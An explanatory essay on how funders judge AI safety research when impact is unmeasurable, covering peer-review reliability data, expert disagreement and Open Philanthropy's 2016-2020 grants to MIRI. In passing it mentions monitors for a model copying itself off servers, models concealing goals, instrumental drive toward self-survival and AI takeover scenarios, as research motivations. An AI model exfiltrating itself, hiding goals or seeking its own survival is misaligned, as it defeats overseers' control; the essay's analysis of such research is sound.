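# Judging AI safety researchers and projects when impact is hard to measure and experts disagree about who helps

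## Why AI safety work is harder to judge than most research

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or a system pursuing goals its makers never intended. Much of it is technical research on how to train, test and monitor AI models. The rest is policy work, training new researchers and building organisations to employ them. AI companies fund a good part of the technical research. Outside the companies, much of the field depends on grants, and funders have to decide who gets them.

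Few people decide which AI safety work gets funded. They are usually called grantmakers, and they investigate proposals and recommend or decide which receive money. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news publication Transformer, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI work at more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals, and a handful of fund managers choose who gets them. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invited judges rate the applicants and each directs a share of the money. Some AI companies and governments, including Britain's, also run grant programmes.

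Grantmakers receive very different requests. A student asking for six months' salary has almost no record. A researcher with an idea for detecting lies in a language model's answers has arguments for it but no results. An institute that wants its budget for the next two years has a record, but admirers and critics read it in opposite ways. Each will offer a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the project should reduce risk. An institute that builds tests for deceptive behaviour might expect companies to adopt the tests, a dangerous model to fail them, and the company to hold that model back. A grantmaker has to judge every step, because an institute can build excellent tests that no company ever adopts.

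People in AI safety often say that their field's researchers and projects are unusually hard to judge. People in many fields would say the same of their own, so the claim needs a baseline.

### How often reviewers agree in ordinary science

Some of the best evidence comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the 2014 programme chairs had two committees independently review the same 170 or so papers, out of 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and one committee rejected roughly half of what the other accepted. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two independent committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. If the committees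 had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

Some of those papers were close calls. Disagreement drops to 16% if we don't count as disagreements the cases that a committee's chair had marked as movable. But the committees disagreed more about which papers were the best. One picked 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. In a companion survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with one another about a third of the time.

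Later results are no better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and reports that the consistency of human reviewers when comparing two papers is 61%, against 50% by chance. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a model to five years of first-round ratings at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The modelled correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the pool grew from 4,833 papers to 40,458. In their simulation, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the accepted papers again, compared with 32% under a lottery.

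Arbuzov and colleagues also found that scores for the same paper agreed about twice as well after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. When they simulated those score changes without adding any new information about the papers, the simulated reviewers agreed more but picked a worse list. A panel's agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although in the real conferences the authors' replies may well have taught the reviewers something. The scores alone can't show whether they did.

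Grant proposals are closer than finished papers to what a grantmaker reads. In the best-known study of them, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, under a close copy of the agency's own process. They found no agreement among the reviewers in either the scores or the written critiques. Each reviewer was consistent in how they listed strengths and weaknesses, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but the same number of weaknesses counted against an application more with some reviewers than with others.

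That zero may reflect the narrow range of applications studied, though. Researchers usually express agreement as a reliability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the applications; 1 is perfect and 0 is noise. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that all 25 applications in the Pier study had won funding, which puts them in about the top 18%. Proposals that good differ little in quality, so the coefficient falls towards zero even if reviewers can easily spot a bad proposal. Erosheva and colleagues got coefficients above 0.6 when they used data on the full range of submissions at two American grant-review bodies. Together, the findings suggest that reviewers can separate sound proposals from weak ones but have great trouble ranking the sound ones.

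The largest recent data set is Norwegian. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders. A single review had a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging over the several reviews each application received lifted that to between 0.50 and 0.65. The gain from extra reviewers follows a standard formula, in which $r$ is the reliability of one review and $R_n$ that of the average of $n$ reviews:

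$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

At $r = 0.18$, it takes 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". Hesselberg and colleagues also found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members on the study's measure, the opposite of what they had predicted.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, a study of European research fellowships, did find very high agreement among raters, perhaps partly because the applicants were so strong. This may be less of an exception than it looks, because if every applicant deserves a high mark and gets one, the raters' scores will be close but won't show who is best.

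In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists reread 48 health proposals. Three reviewers gave a reliability of about 0.2 for the overall score, and it would take twelve to reach 0.5. (All 48 proposals were eventually funded, half of them only after revision, so the objection about a narrow range applies here to some degree.) Ratings of the investigator's quality were noticeably more reliable than ratings on the other criteria. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants. Such evidence is legible, meaning that outsiders can easily check and compare it, as they can with job titles. Legible evidence produces agreement whether or not it predicts good work, and Forscher and colleagues doubt that it does.

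Disagreement among reviewers cannot show that AI safety work is harder to judge, because reviewers in ordinary science also disagree often, and nobody seems to have measured disagreement among AI safety grantmakers on a comparable scale. The closest attempt is an experiment with six evaluators and nine grants. If AI safety work is harder to judge, the reason has to be what happens after the decision and how much damage a wrong decision can do.

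### An outcome nobody may see

Suppose a funder pays a team in 2026 to build a monitor that catches a model trying to copy itself off a company's servers. By 2036, no model has escaped. Perhaps the monitor stopped one. Perhaps no model would ever have tried, or the company would have built the same monitor with its own staff. The funder wants to know the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, person or project. Nobody can observe this directly in any field, but a medical funder can estimate it by comparing thousands of patients, half of whom go without the drug. Cancer research wastes a great deal of money and still makes progress, because clinical trials eventually show which ideas are useful. AI safety funders can't make the same comparison, because the history of advanced AI will happen only once, without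 a control group.

Other research is also hard to judge. Erosheva and colleagues note that ordinary grant review has no accepted gold standard, and that scientists disagree about whether citations are a fair substitute. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a recent literature review as saying that peer review is at best a weak predictor of later research performance. But someone could at least compare reviewers' judgments with that later performance.

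Safety researchers can get feedback before any catastrophe by testing their methods on existing models. For example, a team might train a small model to conceal a goal and then show that its method exposes the goal. Researchers disagree about whether such a method would work on a far more capable model that acquired its goal by accident and has some skill at hiding it. Their views range from thinking that what works on weaker systems mostly carries over, and that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is engineering like any other, to thinking that success on a system that cannot outwit its overseers is almost no evidence about one that can. The gap between existing models and the systems researchers fear has narrowed, so a result on a current model deserves more weight than a similar result did in 2020. But the gap will not close until a feared system exists, which is too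 late to help a grantmaker decide what to fund.

### The pull of problems that give results

If only some kinds of work produce visible results, funders may favor them whether or not they matter most. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes this argument in his postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He illustrates it with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight because the light is better there.

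In Wentworth's example, two newcomers with similar degrees choose different problems. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where the people checking it could be fooled. Bob works on "debate", in which models argue against each other before a judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she doesn't know how to make progress on it, and leaves for policy work. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Nobody has behaved badly. Funders can see that Bob has produced something, but it is hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If the same thing happens across a few hundred careers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems.

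Wentworth also describes a third researcher, Carol, who glimpses the real difficulty, sees no way to make progress on it, flinches, and returns to an easier version of the problem with a ready justification. He proposes recruiting people with about the technical depth of a physics postdoc, who can find ways to start on the hard part, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. A grantmaker who believed this would give less weight to an applicant's output and more to whether the applicant understands the problem.

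Wentworth openly assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and concedes that selection would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob therefore weakens output as evidence of value, since output would attract money in either case, but it does not show that Bob's work is worthless. The flinching story is shakier. Wentworth lists among Carol's rationalisations the beliefs that easier problems give useful marginal progress and that near-term AI systems will help with the harder ones. Those are the main substantive defences of the work, and treating them as symptoms of flinching makes the theory very hard to refute, which should count against it a little.

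Others reply that measurable progress on present models is real evidence, and almost the only kind available. Researchers can test whether an interpretability method, a way of reading a model's internal workings, helps with a task, and the result can count against a fashionable idea. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists among Google DeepMind's outputs a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team tried the method on practical tasks, was disappointed, and gave it lower priority. That should not have happened if researchers simply kept doing whatever produced papers. A follower of Wentworth could answer that the team only moved from one problem where progress is easy to another, and that someone would have caught the measurable dangers anyway.

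Bob is the better investment if results on today's models carry over to later ones. If they don't, Alice's honest report that she is stuck may be worth more than Bob's toy results, but a funder who judges by output will stop funding her. Two competent grantmakers could read the same two files and choose differently only because they disagree about whether results carry over.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to guide funders, shows how the pull can work through a scoring rule. Experts scored areas from a list of 105 in technical safety research, rating importance and tractability from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability meant that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average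 scores. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for instance, scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7, near the top, and six of the ten highest places went to work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's problem, was among eight areas that the experts thought highly important but not tractable on that budget, so a funder who follows the ranking will fund Bob instead.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow research at a disadvantage, and they list the eight areas separately for funders with more money or patience. Their result also counts against Wentworth in one respect, because these experts still rated the hard problem important. They doubted that two years of funding would lead to progress on it, which is roughly what Alice concluded. The scores are fragile. Of 515 people invited, 53 answered, and some of the top-ranked areas rest on three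 or four ratings. The organisers first invited people who had written leading papers in each area and encouraged respondents to rate only what they knew, so many were probably rating their own field.

### How far the experts are apart

People in AI safety call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no shared standard for good work. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, the reviewers disagreed about whether its research was worth much. In a field with settled standards, such as mathematics, referees rarely disagree about whether a proof is valid, even if they disagree about whether it is interesting.

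For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to find out how deeply they disagree. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it could lead to catastrophe, which research direction would reduce the risk most, whether that direction could backfire, and what mistakes the field had made. The interviews showed more opposition to the standard views than McLean expected. Seven people thought that human-level AI would be much like the large language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree that an AI system with the wrong goals could take over, while two explicitly rejected this scenario. Others worried more about inequality, instability or the slow decay of human institutions. A grantmaker who holds one of these views will consider some projects central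 that seem irrelevant to someone who holds another.

There was no consensus on past mistakes. Common complaints included that the field had relied too much on theory, kept too much to itself, scared people off with strange or extreme views, and ignored policy. Some thought it was a mistake to support the leading AI companies, and some thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development. Other people in the field have spent years and a lot of money on each of these, believing they were helping.

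McLean asks readers to take the results lightly, and they should. The interviewer chose people partly for variety of opinion, which will exaggerate some disagreements, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them already took the risk from AI seriously. Not every topic came up in every interview, so if seven people held a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available, so the results leave out its side of that disagreement. McLean also reports that a handful of participants objected to the whole exercise because they thought safety people spend too long thinking about theories of impact.

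A newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), looked beyond the safety community. Its 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) 78% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Much of the older theory in AI safety starts from that idea.

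A funder therefore has trouble finding reviewers who are both independent and informed. Reviewers from the wider AI field would be independent, but four in five of them may not know a concept the proposal depends on. Those who work in AI safety know the concepts but have mostly accepted them already.

### Few judges, many acquaintances

According to Transformer, researchers and funders in the field also work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and are often friends, housemates or couples. Paul Christiano, founder of the safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began as a project of that centre and has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handle these ties in good faith. The article focuses more on the appearance of conflicts,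 and on the risk that a few ideas come to dominate because everyone hears them from the same friends.

NeurIPS, by contrast, hides authors' names from reviewers. A grantmaker deciding whether to pay someone's salary for a year can hardly do that, and might not want to. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had just vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to assess someone you already know. That is surely true, and partly for good reason, since a colleague has seen how the applicant handles a failed experiment, which no application form records. But relying on familiarity puts equally good strangers at a disadvantage. Grantmakers are also in short supply, so often nobody has time to vet those strangers properly. Grantmakers then naturally fall back on credentials that are easy to check, which have the weakness that Forscher and colleagues identified.

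### A few big successes, and some harm

Many funders believe that most of their portfolio's value will come from a few grants. This belief leads to hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. If a funder makes twenty grants of $100,000, and nineteen achieve nothing while the twentieth is worth $10 million, the portfolio has produced five times what was spent, even though only 5% of the grants succeeded. Venture capitalists work this way, but they find out which company was the hit when somebody buys it. A safety funder has to identify the hit using the same kind of judgement it used to choose the grant. The NeurIPS committees' results are also discouraging for hits-based funders, who are looking for outstanding projects, because the committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding.

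The strategy also assumes that a failed grant costs only the money, but in AI safety it may also do harm. A researcher who studies why a model reasons badly may discover how to make it reason better, and the model's developers could use that finding. This is a capabilities externality, a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. A weak safety test can also reassure a company that ought to be worried, and a clumsy campaign can turn officials against the whole subject. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a project's overall effect is good or bad, as distinct from not knowing how large it is.

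A simple formula keeps the two kinds of ignorance apart. Let $p$ be the chance that a project helps and $B$ the size of the benefit if it does. Let $q$ be the chance that it does harm and $H$ the size of that harm. Let $c$ be the chance that the same work would go ahead without the grant. Then the expected value of the grant, before subtracting its cost, is

$$E = (1-c)\,(pB - qH)$$

One grantmaker estimates that a project has a 10% chance of a benefit worth 100 units and a 5% chance of a harm worth 150. Nobody else would fund it, so $c = 0$. Its expected value is 10 − 7.5 = +2.5, and the grantmaker wants to fund it. A colleague agrees about everything except the chance of harm, which the colleague puts at 8%. That gives 10 − 12 = −2, so the colleague would pay to stop the project. They disagree because of a difference of three percentage points in their estimates of a probability that neither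 can measure.

Learning more about $c$ does not resolve the disagreement between these two grantmakers. If another funder would have stepped in half the time, their estimates shrink to +1.25 and −1, but they still disagree about whether the project helps or harms. Averaging helps little. The mean of +2.5 and −2 is +0.25, which describes a harmless project of slight value, and neither grantmaker believes that. In most fields, a funder can treat a split among referees as noise about how good the work is and ask for another opinion. In AI safety, part of the split may be about whether the work should be done at all. By the formula in the Norwegian study, adding reviewers brings the average closer to what reviewers as a group believe. If they all learned their view of $q$ from the same few people, that average can converge on the wrong sign.

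## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried hard to assess the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose work its own staff and other donors had found difficult to judge. Twelve experts reviewed MIRI's recent results, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours studying the ideas behind them. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the papers. Over the next four years it gave MIRI much more, although its opinion of the research hardly changed.

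### A theory of reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). The founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. For several years it mainly wrote about the problem and built a community around it. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main work.

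MIRI called its research agenda "Agent Foundations", where an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical account of what it means for an agent to reason and decide well, and they looked for places where existing theory fails even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

One such place is "logical uncertainty". Nobody knows the digit of π at position $10^{100}$. Classical probability theory requires the claim that it is a 7 to have a probability of 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the digit. A sensible person would still put the probability at one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that allows such estimates and keeps them consistent with each other.

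Another is "reflective reasoning". Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorems imply that a strong enough logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has trouble proving that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained why solving these puzzles could make AI safer. Soares agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic, but considered logic the easiest formal setting in which to study a reasoner that cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. Soares thought that people were unlikely to make a smarter-than-human system reliable unless they understood in principle how it reasoned, and that basic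 research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first. Soares traced most of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers to these two beliefs.

### Twelve reviewers and five results

Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, did much of the work of assessing MIRI's research. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy: three finished papers, an unfinished draft, and a result that nobody had yet written up. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflective reasoning.

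Open Philanthropy asked for the selection to favour newer staff. A larger grant would pay for more researchers, so it wanted to know what a recent hire could do. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers read each written paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the unwritten result, which they heard in person because MIRI had asked for confidentiality.

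According to an email that Soares published, Beckstead gave the two groups different questions. He asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and how difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. He asked only the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much the risk from AI would fall if more of this work were done. This was a sensible way to deal with the shortage of reviewers who are both independent and informed, since a professor of machine learning can judge a proof without having an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

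The advisers were less independent. All four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. That paper set out a research programme much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's was. The advisers were probably among the best-qualified people available, but they had already chosen a different approach.

After the reviews came in, the advisers met for a day with Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

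### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

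Open Philanthropy described the output it had reviewed as about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains two outside reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper about learning to make predictions when the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps another month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer had found gaps in MIRI's proof but suspected that they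 could be repaired. The estimates differ roughly tenfold, but neither reviewer was impressed, so the disagreement mattered less to the verdict than it might have.

"Inductive Coherence", a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, fared only a little better. One outside reviewer found it clear and apparently correct but saw no reason to care about the properties it established. The same reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, which makes it useless in practice. Another wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. The adviser who reviewed it praised the writing but argued that a guarantee about what a system does given unlimited time is little help in understanding a system that must act after limited thought. This adviser also thought it very possible that they had misunderstood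 and misjudged the result.

The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", in which Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a working version of reflective reasoning inside a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs. Their work allows reasoning about a program that checks proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth, though each further level requires stronger mathematical assumptions. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone.

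One adviser agreed that the paper seemed the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and seldom on proofs. The other adviser thought it about as promising as other proposals in the field. A panel of logicians would probably have given the paper a high score, but a grantmaker would have learned almost nothing from that score about whether the work would make AI safer.

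### MIRI expected this

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews before they were written. Soares estimated the probability that outside reviewers would call each paper "bad", "meh" or "good", and warned that the numbers were rough.

| Paper | Soares's odds: bad / meh / good | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | One outside review, strongly favourable |
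| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed; Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two outside reviews, neither enthusiastic |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two outside reviews, both negative |

Soares expected a lukewarm reception, and the reception was mostly lukewarm. But the paper on reflection did much better than the forecast odds suggested, and one reviewer found serious technical flaws in "Asymptotic Convergence", which Soares had said would be surprising. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

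MIRI had also made a broader prediction, which matters more for judging the review. Open Philanthropy reports it fairly: reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews say little. Bayes' rule shows how little, with "cool" standing for unenthusiastic reviews:

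$$\frac{P(\text{progress}\mid\text{cool})}{P(\text{no progress}\mid\text{cool})}=\frac{P(\text{progress})}{P(\text{no progress})}\times\frac{P(\text{cool}\mid\text{progress})}{P(\text{cool}\mid\text{no progress})}$$

Suppose a grantmaker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and a 95% chance that reviewers would be unenthusiastic if it has not. If there is also an 80% chance that they would be unenthusiastic when it has, unenthusiastic reviews lower the chance of real progress only to 46%. If good work would get such reviews just 30% of the time, the chance falls to 24%. People who read the same reviews can still disagree about whether 80% or 30% is closer to the truth.

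Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the higher one. In an email that Soares appended to the comments, he argued that techniques good enough for a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have had the idea themselves. He took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, the time a graduate student would need is nearly the wrong measure. The argument has some merit, because posing the right question can be harder than answering it and produces less visible work. But a group making no progress could offer the same defence, so anyone who accepts it needs another way to tell whether a group is making progress. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to what it was already doing, which included long conversations with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

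A bad review could still be evidence against Soares's forecasts, since he gave a 45% chance that the advisers would judge "Inductive Coherence" to be good progress by MIRI's own standards, and only a 15% chance that they would call it bad. The adviser whose review Open Philanthropy published thought the paper did little to address the problem. That should count against MIRI somewhat, even for a reader who expected the outside professors to be unimpressed.

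### The reply

MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and said most of the criticisms were reasonable. Its main defence was that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had since led directly to a more significant result called logical induction, so it was more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been steps in the right direction. If reviewers had missed this, either MIRI had explained itself badly or nobody could easily judge the papers' importance from the papers alone.

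Soares explained that one paper gave a method for assigning probabilities that are consistent with known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method for assigning probabilities that fit observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π comes to consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. Soares agreed that neither algorithm was very interesting by itself. But the simple ways of getting these two properties were surprisingly incompatible, at least on the surface, and the attempt to combine their advantages produced the better theory.

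Soares had therefore listed the two papers as a single result among MIRI's best five. A game theory paper was fifth on that list. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from outsiders, but the review did not cover it. The reviewers received the single result as two separate papers, and neither half was impressive alone. Most funders have to judge research in whatever units researchers write it up, but Open Philanthropy at least heard the case for treating the two papers as one result.

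Some of the technical exchanges favored MIRI or were at least left unresolved. A reviewer had asked why MIRI ignored the simplest standard algorithm for prediction, and Soares answered that the paper contained an example built to make that algorithm fail. Soares responded to the complaint about running time by saying that the best existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so even an absurdly slow algorithm was an advance.

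An adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, a fix for systematic overconfidence in a popular training method. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it anyway. His argument was about counterfactual impact and didn't depend on whether MIRI's theorems were hard.

### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and said it chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude.

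Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI some money partly because the reviewers might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge the results. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy took this as a possible sign that deeper understanding led to a more favorable view of MIRI. But Christiano was also a former collaborator, so he could equally have been optimistic because he shared MIRI's assumptions, and one adviser's opinion isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

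The funder also wanted more people working on AI safety, and more variety in how they thought about it. It expected MIRI to be good at finding ways in which standard approaches might fail. MIRI had begun a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better than the first. It had also been useful in ways that had little to do with theorems. MIRI was among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving an AI system the right values, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money for that alone. Part of the grant repaid MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

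Open Philanthropy also had reservations beyond the research. MIRI's staff had little practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to be associated with it. It therefore saw MIRI's public advocacy as both an achievement and a source of harm. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new kind of impact.

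### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017, sooner than expected, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, a little less than the sum Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, the result MIRI had pointed to in its reply. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI had devised an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, often reaching sensible values long before anyone can prove or refute the statement. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and guarantees that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Like its predecessors, it is far too slow to use in practice.

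The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's work. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it said there was now a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because by then it had made several other grants in the area.

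This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving. If one review raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the expected benefit triples, even though a typical adviser would still think failure very likely. The review would barely have changed the average of the advisers' opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later built a process around funding what its most enthusiastic judges want.

A funder who keeps looking for an enthusiast will often find one. If each expert has a 5% chance of loving a worthless result, the chance that at least one expert in twelve will love it is 46%. This reviewer's praise is more informative than that, because outstanding researchers presumably love fewer than one in twenty weak results. But a review of logical induction mainly addresses the doubt about technical quality. The advisers also objected that such theory would not apply to systems trained by deep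 learning, and a better theorem of the same kind does little to answer that objection.

The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could spend it as it thought best. Bourgon writes that in 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from Agent Foundations to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. It kept most of that work private. So Open Philanthropy raised its support largely because of a success in one line of research, just as MIRI was putting most of its effort into another that outsiders mostly could not read.

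### Averaging the allocations

Open Philanthropy used a committee to set the next two grants, instead of relying on one programme officer's recommendation. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who set grant sizes for several of the funder's largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including MIRI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.) Members read materials from the organisations and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and each grantee received the average of the members' figures.

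Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it had found it hard to decide how large each grant should be, and because it did not think it understood these organisations well enough to oversee them, given how much of their money it supplied. It hoped that more judges would make the decisions less idiosyncratic and give each organisation more people to answer to. It chose averaging over a majority vote or consensus so that individual judgement would still count, in keeping with its hits-based approach.

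Suppose five members would give an organisation $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $7 million. Averaging their figures gives a grant of $2 million. Taking the median would give $1 million, and requiring everyone's agreement might give nothing. Averaging lets the member who favours $7 million raise the grant, but only by a fifth of that amount.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. A member who thinks $2 million is right, and expects the other four to say $1 million each, can get the desired average by voting for $6 million. Nothing suggests that anyone on the committee did this, and colleagues who discuss their reasons beforehand would probably notice. But discussion can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, as in the simulated conference reviews of Arbuzov and colleagues.

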